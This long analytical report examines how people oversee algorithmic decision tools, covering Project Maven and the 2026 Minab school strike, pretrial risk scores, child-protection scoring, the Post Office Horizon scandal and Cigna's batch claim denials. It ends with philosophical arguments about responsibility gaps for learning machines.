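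Bot Mutiny reports, citing Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, that Maven's first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10%. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because developers had trained the models on thousands of hours of footage from there. Manson also quotes Maven's integration lead, Colin Carroll, calling Somalia "more of a free-for-all" than better-known conflicts, which suggests that the military was less cautious there regardless of the software it used.

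The figures don't show that Maven caused the additional deaths, and Shabibi doesn't claim they do. But they are evidence against the claim that AI had made the campaign safer for civilians, since any improvement in accuracy was too small to prevent a rise in deaths per strike. Comparing April to November 2017 with the months after Maven's arrival would be more informative, because the looser rules applied in both periods. The best comparison would be between strikes that used Maven and strikes that did not, but the Pentagon rarely says which strikes used it. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* reports that the first publicly known victim of a strike in which officials acknowledged using AI was Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student whom US forces killed in Iraq in 2024.

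### When finding targets is no longer the limit

The larger number of strikes in Somalia points to a risk that would remain even if every officer reviewed targets perfectly. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that the laws of war permit attacks on enemy forces but don't require them, and that armies have often held back simply because they could not find more targets. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day, about 180 times as many. Attacking them all could cause far more destruction without breaking any rule, because the law assesses civilian harm one attack at a time.

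Ben Daniel (2026) makes a harsher version of this argument in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*. Daniel argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. Individual review offers little protection against this, since each reviewer sees one target and nobody has to justify the total.

Shereshevsky considers it an open question whether a state fighting a bitter urban war would destroy much less without such software. The state might attack every target its analysts could find by hand, in which case their working hours would still limit the number of targets. But it might also stop selecting individual targets and bomb whole districts, as air forces did in the Second World War, and then the lack of software would not protect anyone.

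## The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Bombs had begun falling on Tehran that morning, and teachers were phoning parents to collect their children early. The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of it. US forces were attacking the base. The New York Times (2026) reported that, according to the preliminary findings of a US military investigation, US forces hit the school by mistake after relying on out-of-date information.

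Several people and computer systems could have revealed that the building had become a school. The dispute over AI's role is about why none of them prevented the strike.

### What officials have admitted

The US government has not accepted responsibility. President Trump at first blamed Iran, and about four months later still said "I don't think it was us", according to *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Admiral Cooper, the regional commander, came closest to an official admission when he testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The physical evidence points to the United States more strongly than his testimony does. A video that The New York Times verified shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base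 beside the school, and only the United States was using Tomahawks in the war.

The Pentagon gave its investigation to a general from outside Central Command, the headquarters that ran the war. According to a CNN report in Egypt Independent, members of Congress say the general submitted a first version in April and Central Command then held on to it. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released the findings. After a 2021 strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, the Defense Department took less than a month to accept responsibility. Without those findings, most of the public evidence about how the school in Minab became a target comes from anonymous officials, and some of it only from one outlet's summary of another's reporting.

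Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. The best-documented figure is in Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and the AP reports that Airwars puts the total between 157 and 168. A UN fact-finding mission also counted 157 dead, including 123 children, though a separate UN communication cited information that at least 168 people had died. O'Connor gives 156, and Amnesty International (2026) gives 168.

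Iranian authorities gave the highest death tolls. Officials reported at least 175 deaths, and state media reported that at least 168 children and 14 teachers were killed, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. State media may have mistaken a total of 168 deaths for the number of children killed. Iran kept most foreign journalists out of the country, so outsiders could not check the figures at the site.

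### An old entry and newer evidence

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of possible targets for the US military. Each entry has a number and an agency responsible for keeping it up to date. *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, a Washington Post report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, says either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff was probably responsible for the Minab entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, says its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

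Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* cites a former senior defence official as saying that specialists add buildings to the database under several layers of oversight, but may not review an entry again until someone considers a strike. If this is right, an entry can be correct when written and become wrong years later without anyone noticing. The review before a strike then has to catch every change since the entry was written.

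The entry for the school still labelled it a military target. One person told the Post that the military had identified the building as a factory, while another knew of an arms depot in the area and was unsure whether the missiles had hit the intended building. But Amnesty International found that guided weapons had struck the school directly, along with 12 structures in the base. The missiles therefore probably hit the point planners had chosen, and the mistake was about what stood there.

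Satellite images could have shown that the entry was wrong. Between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the school and the base. The New York Times also found that watchtowers near the building had disappeared, three public entrances had opened, a sports field had appeared on the asphalt, and the walls were now blue and pink. When the DIA's information is old, intelligence officers are supposed to check it against newer material from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies and examines satellite images.

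The Decoder reports, citing the Times, that the military used seven-year-old images. These would date from about 2019 and should still have raised doubts, because the fence and separate entrances had been there for at least three years by then, and the Post found a play area in Google Earth images from as early as 2017. The age of the images alone therefore does not explain the mistake. Either nobody examined them closely, or the people who did were not checking whether the building was still military.

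At least one analyst noticed the changes and, in 2019, recorded them in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the official target database. A US official told the AP that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years ago, but the discovery did not spread widely enough between agencies. According to The Decoder, people reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

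In July, Senator Kaine's office (2026) asked the Pentagon why it had ignored the analyst's concerns. The Pentagon may not have ignored them. If the people choosing targets never saw the analyst's note, the failure lies with whoever left the two systems unconnected. If someone read the note and kept the school on the list anyway, that person made a much more serious mistake.

### The checks before the strike

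Three sources told CNN that the software the military used to develop targets repeatedly warned users to re-verify old intelligence and that officials ignored the warnings, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). CNN's later report, carried by KEYT, says senior commanders chose to ignore them for "expediency" as they hurried to provide targets for the start of the war.

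If this is accurate, the commanders knew that they were relying on old information, even if they did not know about the school. It is less clear how specific the warnings were. If hundreds of entries carried the same warning, that might explain why nobody singled out the school's entry, but it would also have been a reason to re-check the whole group.

The base in Minab would have been a deliberate target, meaning one that planners choose in advance. According to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, military lawyers usually scrutinise the list of such targets, and reviewers look at each one again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images in detail. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had asked for this at Minab.

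Commanders can also order target vetting, a separate check of the intelligence behind a target. Vetting is optional, but a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It remains unclear whether Central Command carried it out at Minab. Three people who know the process told the Post that older targets may not have received an updated check because the operation was so fast and so large.

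Another safeguard is the no-strike list, a record of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the AP that people there knew the list was out of date. He said work on updating it stopped after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth shrank the office. An incomplete list can be worse than no list at all if planners treat a building's absence from it as evidence that no civilians use the building.

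Central Command also had its own civilian-harm team. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that it had shrunk from ten people to one by July. Bloomberg reported that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the school before the strike, and linked this to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a wider programme, launched in 2022, that called for planners to map where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that its policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the following year, but they were judging many operations, and their view is not evidence that the programme would have saved this school.

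The team's size matters because US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If comparing one target with recent images and public information takes an hour, checking 1,000 targets would take ten people 12.5 working days and one person 125. A team of ten could have checked them all during several weeks of planning, though not overnight, or it could have started with buildings beside homes and schools.

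The pace on the day is a weaker explanation. Planners had known about the base for years, and the United States and Israel chose when to start the war. Fifty analysts could have done the same 1,000 checks in two and a half days. The Israeli military has said that the two countries spent thousands of hours identifying sites to strike, so there was time for more checking, at least of targets that had long been on the list. The Post reports that planners added hundreds of locations in the last few weeks, which may have taken up analysts' time. It is not known whether the school was among them.

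### Human error or reliance on AI

Early reports mostly cleared AI of blame. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake and that it probably reflected a common human error in wartime. A similar error led to the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, when the CIA gave the US military a wrong location based on old maps. That bombing involved no AI, which shows that stale data and poor checking are enough to cause this kind of mistake.

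Albergotti went further and argued that AI would probably not have made the error, because an internet search or a closer look at satellite images could have revealed the school. Albergotti also blamed people for missing subtle changes. The later reports about the 2019 note weaken this claim, since an analyst had seen and recorded the changes, so the failure was at least partly organisational.

A different use of AI could have found the school, but the AI in use may still have contributed to the strike. Central Command used Maven, the targeting software described in the previous section. According to Bloomberg's sources, who were involved in the Pentagon's internal review, Maven took in the old records and included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. EconoTimes' *Petraeus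 Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises these claims and adds that Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes.

A French summary of Bloomberg's report, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, lists faulty intelligence, old images and excessive use of Maven as contributing causes. Its headline makes the stronger claim that AI was behind the strike, which suggests that AI was the main cause rather than one of several. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

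David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that a person made the final decision. This was his own assessment, and it does little to settle the dispute, because a person can make the final decision and still rely too much on a recommendation, as the doctors in the wrong-advice trials did.

Others blame the institution. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) discusses the school strike alongside two earlier US strikes that killed civilians in Afghanistan, in 2015 and 2021. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI that merely copies current practice can speed up the same error. He added that armed forces rarely ask for features that would prevent civilian harm, and so do not get them.

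These explanations are compatible. The old entry was necessary for the mistake as reported, because the school would not have been a target if the entry had been correct. Overreliance on Maven would help explain why people did not discover the error, and the cuts and the rush would help explain why so few people were checking. The disagreement is about whether the same staff, with the same data and deadline, would have checked more carefully if they had drawn up the list by hand.

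### What records could settle the dispute

Maven and the target database probably keep logs of who opened which file and when. Investigators could use those logs, along with interviews and training documents, to test the explanations against each other.

| Question | Answer that points to bad data and haste | Answer that points to overreliance on Maven |
|---|---|---|
| When did the school become a planned target? | Before planners used Maven | After Maven selected it from the database |
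| How often did reviewers open recent images? | Equally rarely for all targets | Less often for targets that Maven recommended |
| What did staff think Maven had checked? | They knew it had not checked the age of the data | They thought it had |
| What did commanders do about the warnings? | They saw them and went ahead to save time | They went ahead because Maven had recommended the targets |

The second question is the most useful because it compares how people behaved with and without a recommendation. But if Maven supplied most of its targets in the busiest week, reviewers might have checked those targets less only because they had less time. Investigators would therefore have to compare targets that the same people reviewed at about the same time.

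A former senior defence official told the Post that it would be surprising if the site had not been on a target list before Maven. But reviewers may have taken Maven's recommendation as confirmation that an old target was still valid, in which case the software would have contributed to the mistake even though it had not found the target.

### Relying on a check that nobody made

"Too much confidence" in Maven could mean that staff found its list convincing because it looked thorough, or that they believed Maven would flag outdated entries. It is unclear from the published accounts which was the case, but the second possibility raises the question of whether people can misuse a machine that works exactly as designed.

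Suppose that 20 of 1,000 database entries are wrong because the buildings have changed use. Comparing the entries with recent images would catch 90% of these errors and leave two. If Maven has not made this comparison but an officer thinks it has, the officer expects two errors when there are still 20. The officer then has a reason to check less, even though Maven is working as specified.

This is an offloading error. The officer has stopped doing a task because they believe a machine does it, when in fact nobody does. The error also counts as complacency, even though the software works as designed, because the software's list can be no more reliable than the records it is based on.

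People can make the same error without a machine. Before the Belgrade bombing, military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. Maven may make such assumptions more likely because it can show images, reports and coordinates on a single screen, which can give the impression that someone has compared them. It also lets a small staff handle more targets, so each mistaken assumption can affect more of them.

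Who is at fault depends on what the staff could have known. If the screen displayed a ten-year-old entry just like one from the previous week, or if trainers implied that Maven vetted its sources, the belief was understandable and the designers or trainers share the blame. A software company can fairly reply that it does not maintain the military's database, but the risk of outdated or inaccurate data was well known. Jack Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's early work on Maven, told the Post that supplying "current and accurate data" had been the biggest challenge since the programme's early days.

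CNN's account fits this explanation less well, because commanders who bypassed a warning that old intelligence needed re-verifying knew the check had not been done. They took a risk to save time rather than trusting a machine to remove it. Both accounts could be true if commanders bypassed the warnings while staff below them assumed that Maven, or someone else, had dealt with the problem. In that case, training the staff to question Maven would not address the commanders' decision.

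The law also requires an attacking force to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military (Human Rights Watch, 2026). A later section considers who is accountable when a machine is involved.

### What has changed since the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven. It can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether civilians use a building. According to The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, the military has also added more public information and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

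These changes suggest that the earlier version did not re-check its data well enough, but they do not prove that it caused the strike, because organisations often add safeguards after an accident whatever its cause. The new function gives staff more reason to expect Maven to detect an old entry. How much they should rely on it depends on the share of old entries it catches, which the Pentagon has not published.

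More warnings will help only if someone has time to act on them. If Maven flagged 100 of 1,000 targets and each took an hour to re-check, the work would take 100 hours instead of the 1,000 needed to re-check every target. But a commander who bypassed the earlier warnings for speed could bypass these too, unless the rules blocked strikes on flagged targets until a named person had examined recent evidence.

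Maven still cannot correct the military's official databases. An analyst who uses it to discover that a building has become a school must also make sure someone changes the database entry. Otherwise the discovery could stay in one system while the error remains in another, as happened with the note from 2019.

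## Machine evidence in courts, child protection and insurance

The planners who put the Minab school on a target list could have compared the old database entry with a newer satellite image. Judges, child-protection workers and insurance doctors also receive machine outputs, but they don't always have the time to check them or anything to check them against.

### What a pretrial risk score tells a judge

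After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the person can go home until the trial, and on what conditions. Many courts give the judge a risk score to help. Most of these scores are weighted checklists, according to *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019). Developers study old cases to find which facts are associated with later offending, and assign points to each fact. A new defendant's score is the sum of the points for the facts that apply to them.

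The Public Safety Assessment, which dozens of jurisdictions use, considers a person's age and eight facts about their criminal history, but not race or gender. It rates the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new crime on separate scales from 1 to 6, and adds a warning flag for violent crime. Local rules turn these results into a recommendation, such as release on a signed promise to return or only on payment of cash bail.

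A score describes a group of people, so if 30 of every 100 people with a certain score are arrested again, a judge can't tell from the score which 30 they will be. The score also predicts what people will do if released without bail, not whether bail would change what they do. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, point out that bail might stop one defendant from offending, have no effect on a second and make a third more likely to offend, even if all three have the same score.

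### Two trials of showing judges the score

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff calculated the score for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the person's job, family or criminal record.

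In the first 1,891 cases, the judge's decision matched the recommendation 69.9% of the time without the score and 75.5% of the time with it. Seeing the score therefore moved about six decisions in 100 towards the recommendation.

Researchers can't easily tell whether those decisions improved, because nobody knows what a person given cash bail would have done if released on a signature instead. Randomisation solves part of this problem. Suppose each group of 1,000 people contains the same unknown number who would stay out of trouble if released on a signature. Researchers can count the people in each group who were released this way and did stay out of trouble. If there are 550 in the group without the score and 560 in the group with it, then ten fewer people in the second group got cash bail unnecessarily, though nobody can identify them.

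Using this method, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that showing the judge the score did not significantly reduce mistakes or make the judge noticeably better at choosing which recommendations to reject. Always following the score would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge imposed. But the score recommended bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge working alone imposed it in 25%. A stricter rule usually catches more harmless people, so some of the score's disadvantage probably came from the county's choice of threshold rather than poor prediction.

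The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), also found that decisions changed but results did not. Among people with a score of 5 for new crime, release on a signature fell from 58% to 45% when the score was available. New crimes, missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly.

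The researchers' best guesses are that the score did not separate risky people from safe ones very well, and that bail changed the behaviour of only about 5% of people. At that rate, a score that changes six decisions in 100 would change the behaviour of about three people in 1,000, which is too few for a trial of this size to detect.

A second trial, in Utah, covered 9,855 cases. The judges decided from paper files, without a hearing, and were much stricter than the score recommended. Figures from Imai and colleagues imply that judges who had not seen the score set cash bail for about 80% of the people it recommended releasing, compared with 72% for judges who had seen it. The more harm one thinks it does to make people pay bail or stay in jail, the stronger the case for showing judges the score.

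### Whether judges' departures from the score helped

Some judges depart from a score because they have goals it leaves out. In 2002, Virginia introduced a score for people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences, and recommended alternatives to jail or prison for the 25% at lowest risk. Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just above and below the cutoff. Those who narrowly qualified as low-risk were six percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But fewer than half of all the people recommended for an alternative got one, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

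Judges were especially lenient with young defendants, who have high scores because young people reoffend more often. If judges had followed every recommendation, young people's chance of being locked up would have risen by 15 points relative to older people's, but it rose by only four. A judge can assess the risk correctly and still think a 19-year-old deserves less blame than a 40-year-old, so this leniency is not a failure of prediction. In the published version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that strict adherence would have put fewer people in prison overall but lengthened young people's sentences.

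Other departures from the score are harder to defend. In the courts where it seemed to have the most influence, judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with black defendants who had the same score.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in another American city and found that 90% did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of their overrides were no better than random. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), judges rejected 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. On average, the misconduct rate among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had released the same number.

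The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They were no more experienced than their colleagues, but they said they paid attention to relevant facts the algorithm did not use, such as drug problems. The weaker judges became stricter with everybody after hearing that an unrelated defendant had committed a serious violent crime while on release. According to *Man and machine* (2026), they were also more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor guide to whether someone will misbehave. The study included only 62 judges.

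These findings are compatible with the Wisconsin trial because Angelova and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm that released the same share of people, which removes the effect of a strict threshold. Together, the studies suggest that departures help when a judge knows something relevant that the score omits, but that judges usually depart without such knowledge.

A recommendation can also change the consequences a judge faces for a decision. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they suffer more for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have reoffended. A low score gives them some protection. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. At one Dane County hearing described by PBS Wisconsin, the official called the choice "a close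 call" and followed the score.

### Child-protection workers who saw the wrong score

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began giving its child-protection hotline staff a risk score to help them decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The software used public records to estimate how likely each child was to enter care or be the subject of another report, and displayed a number from 1 to 20. If the score for entering care was 18 or more, the software labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and the call worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

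The county later discovered that a fault had given the software wrong information. Some database searches had returned zero when they should have found, for example, earlier contact with child-protection services. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. This gave them a rare record of how professionals had responded to machine errors in real cases.

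Workers were good at avoiding omission errors. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. When a case should have carried the mandatory label, the displayed score made little difference to whether they investigated it, even if the displayed score for entering care was more than 12 points too low.

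The workers did less well with false alarms. They investigated 66% of all cases that the software labelled mandatory, and 57% of those it labelled wrongly. They therefore caught 43% of the wrong labels, but they also rejected many correct ones. If a fifth of the labels were wrong, for example, workers rejected about nine wrong labels and 25 correct ones in every 100 labelled cases. Some of those 25 may have been good decisions, because the score was never meant to settle a case alone and the caller may have given a harmless explanation.

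The workers did take the software into account. After it was introduced, they investigated 71% of the cases that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58%, while the overall share of cases they investigated stayed at about 45%. Later visits to families also support their judgement. Among investigated cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low and for 15% of the others. Opening a case was also a human judgement and doesn't prove that a child was in danger, but social workers made that decision after someone had seen the family.

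The workers could do this because they had heard the call and could look at the original records. When the software treated a family's history as blank, the history was still in the county's system. The workers only had to form their own view of the family and act on it, even if they didn't realise that the software was faulty.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it also helped that staff had time to read the records and had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. The software gave no reasons for its scores, and the researchers could not tell whether reasons would have exposed the fault or discouraged staff from looking further. They could not test any of these explanations because all the staff worked under the same conditions.

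### The Post Office and the presumption that computers work

Britain's Post Office used accounting software called Horizon in its branches, many of them run by self-employed sub-postmasters. The software calculated how much money each branch should have. If the till held less, the sub-postmaster was expected to make up the difference and might face prosecution for theft or false accounting. Faults in Horizon caused it to report shortfalls that did not exist, and courts convicted hundreds of innocent people.

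Recounting the cash could not reveal such a fault, because the mistake was in Horizon's figure for how much cash there should have been. In many cases that figure was also the main evidence that any money was missing.

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require anyone who relied on a computer record in an English court to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended that courts instead presume that machines were working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. It made clear that this included computers, according to IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020). SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) traces the current rule to an Act of 1999.

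A defendant can rebut the presumption with evidence of a fault, but as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) points out, the person who has to do this is often the one who knows least about the technology. A sub-postmaster could see the totals on the screen but not the program or the supplier's records of known faults. They couldn't ask for the right record without knowing roughly what had gone wrong, which they needed the record to find out. The Post Office was in a far better position to look for errors, but under the rule it had no reason to do so before going to court.

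The presumption also encourages a mistake about probability. Suppose that software produces 10,000 monthly branch accounts and gets 99.9% of them right, but creates a false shortfall in the other ten. If money has gone missing in 20 branches, there will be 30 shortfalls, and a third of them will be false. A court sees only the branches with shortfalls, so the software's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether the shortfall in a given case is real.

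In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice published *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, a call for evidence on changing the presumption. It closed that April. After the public inquiry into Horizon published the first volume of its final report that July, Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* described the presumption as still in force. It also mentioned reports that the courts service had covered up a fault in its own software that caused evidence to disappear from view. In September 2026 the ministry's web page still listed the call for evidence as closed, with no published outcome, so the presumption had probably not changed.

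Bringing back section 69 would put the burden on the side with better access to the software, but prosecutors would have to prove that every phone and till was working. A narrower rule could require prosecutors to hand over fault records whenever the main evidence of a crime is a figure that software calculated. That would have helped the sub-postmasters without obstructing cases where nobody has reason to doubt the computer.

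### Insurance denials signed in batches

In 2023, the American news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated how the health insurer Cigna handled some claims. An algorithm called PxDx compared the patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it. Consumer Action (2023) explains that when the two did not match, Cigna's doctors signed the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit", and added that 50 claims took ten seconds, according to Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*.

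The investigation found that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Giving each claim the ten minutes needed to read a short file would have taken 50,000 hours. A doctor signing a batch may not have looked at any individual claim, so the average doesn't mean that each one was looked at for 1.2 seconds.

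Public Citizen's *Pro Publica reports that health insurer Cigna doctors denied 300,000 claims* quotes a figure of roughly 60,000 denials by a single doctor in one month. If that doctor had spent 160 working hours on nothing else, each claim would have received less than ten seconds.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and disputed that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said it had created the system to pay for routine screenings faster by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. This is a reasonable use of software. If a claim has the wrong code, returning it for correction may not require a doctor either. But a doctor's signature suggests that the doctor has considered whether the patient needed the test, which requires looking at the patient's details.

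Whether this was lawful depends partly on the same distinction. Many states require insurers' medical directors to review patient files, according to Becker's. Two Cigna members sued in federal court in California, alleging that the company had broken state rules requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review, according to The Hospitalist. California has since passed a law, in force from 2025, that allows only a qualified health professional to decide that care is not medically necessary. Such a law rules out denial by software alone, but a doctor who approves a batch of denials without reading the files could appear to comply unless regulators also check what the doctor read.

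### What the call workers had that others lacked

| Reviewer | Independent information | Time | Authority to disagree | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail judge in Dane County | Police account, sometimes lawyers' statements | A hearing | Full | Only on people released |
| Call worker in Allegheny County | The call and original records | Enough to read the records | Yes, with approval for the highest scores | Visits to families, if investigated |
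| Court in a Horizon case | Often little beyond the software's own figures | A trial | Full | Years late |
| Cigna doctor | Patient's file, reportedly unopened | 1.2 seconds on average | Formal | Only from patients who appealed |

Independent information seems the most basic of the four conditions, because the others are little use without it. A Horizon trial could last for days without bringing anyone closer to finding the fault. The sub-postmasters had independent information, since they knew whether they had taken the money, but they had no authority to correct the accounts. The Cigna doctors had the authority and could have opened the files, but ten seconds was too little time to read 50 of them.

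The bail judges' results are harder to explain, because they had other information, a hearing and full authority. Their task may have been more difficult than that of the workers in Allegheny County, who could look up facts about a family's past that the software had lost. A bail judge had to predict someone's behaviour better than the score did, and could not look up the answer. Reviewers may therefore be better at correcting a machine's facts than at improving its forecasts.

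Feedback was incomplete in all four cases, and in two of them the victims of an error could unintentionally hide it. A sub-postmaster who covered a false shortfall with their own savings made the accounts balance again. A patient who paid a few hundred dollars instead of appealing left Cigna with another unchallenged denial. If the algorithm wrongly denied 100 of 1,000 claims and only five of those patients appealed, an insurer that counted successful appeals would estimate an error rate of at most 0.5% instead of the true 10%.

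## Who answers for a decision made with a machine

One former doctor said Cigna's doctors could deny 50 claims in ten seconds. A doctor who did this was formally responsible for every denial but may not have influenced any of them. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of responsibility that help describe such cases. Role responsibility covers the duties that come with a job, and causal responsibility is how much a person contributed to the result. Moral responsibility means deserving blame or praise, and legal responsibility means a court can punish the person or make them pay.

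### The argument that nobody is responsible

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed.

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for a result only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose between alternatives.
2. A machine that keeps learning while in use can act in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict or prevent.
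3. Nobody is therefore responsible for some of the harm that such machines do.

The ordinary rule for assigning responsibility works well for a candle. Someone who burns the house down with one is responsible because everybody knows how candles behave, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible. Matthias contrasts this with a lift system that learns an office tower's traffic patterns and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, at great cost to the business. The rule is hard to apply here because the owner used the lift as instructed and the maker built it properly. A system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

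Matthias dismissed the idea of having an expert check each decision. In one example, a program diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist, and nobody would need it if an expert could check every diagnosis. This reasoning was hasty, since hospitals now use such software alongside experts. But Matthias also argued that people cannot supervise a machine that has more information than they do or works too fast for them, and this applies to many reviewers who formally make the final decision.

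In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) adds the moral premise that killing in war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that knowingly bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned buyers that it could attack the wrong people, and they could not predict what it would learn. The commander sent it into battle but did not choose that target. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too young to bear the blame themselves. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

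Sparrow thought that requiring human approval would avoid the problem for a while. But a version of it still arises when a fighter pilot relies on a computer to identify an aircraft as hostile. A pilot with no other evidence makes the final decision but has little control over whether it is right. This example is much closer to today's decision-support systems than the autonomous bomber is.

### Which step the replies reject

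| Reply | Claim it rejects |
|---|---|
| Commanders and makers answer for choosing to use or sell the machine | Responsibility requires control over each thing the machine does |
| A senior person can accept responsibility in advance | Responsibility requires control at all |
| Limits set in advance preserve control | Nobody can control a machine whose actions they can't fully predict |
| Any gap is an institution's own choice | Learning machines make gaps unavoidable |

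Filler defends the first reply in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* with the example of a US Navy captain who is asleep when the ship collides with another. The Navy still holds the captain responsible, because a captain has to build a crew that acts properly without constant supervision. By the same reasoning, a commander who authorises a targeting system answers for what it does. Matthias partly accepts this for makers, allowing that a company could be responsible for selling a self-learning lift without properly advertising its dangers.

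The captain's case is easier than Sparrow's, though. When a crew collides with another ship, somebody has usually been negligent, and better training might have prevented it. If a commander tested a system thoroughly and it failed in a way no test could have revealed, it is less clear what the commander should have done differently.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but argue that a person of sufficiently high standing could fill the gap by accepting responsibility in advance, which they call a "blank check". Consent makes punishing that person less unfair, but it does not show that they did anything wrong. Punishing them would therefore satisfy a victim's family only if the family wanted someone to answer for the death rather than the person at fault. A general who faced real penalties would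 at least have a strong reason to demand good tests.

The most practical way to keep a weapon under human control is to set limits in advance. A commander can restrict a system to certain kinds of target, a certain area and a certain number of hours, and Filler argues that the commander exercises human judgement in setting those limits. But a limit preserves control only if the machine can follow it reliably. A machine can reliably stay within a boundary on a map, but it can't follow an instruction to attack only military buildings if it can't tell which buildings are military.

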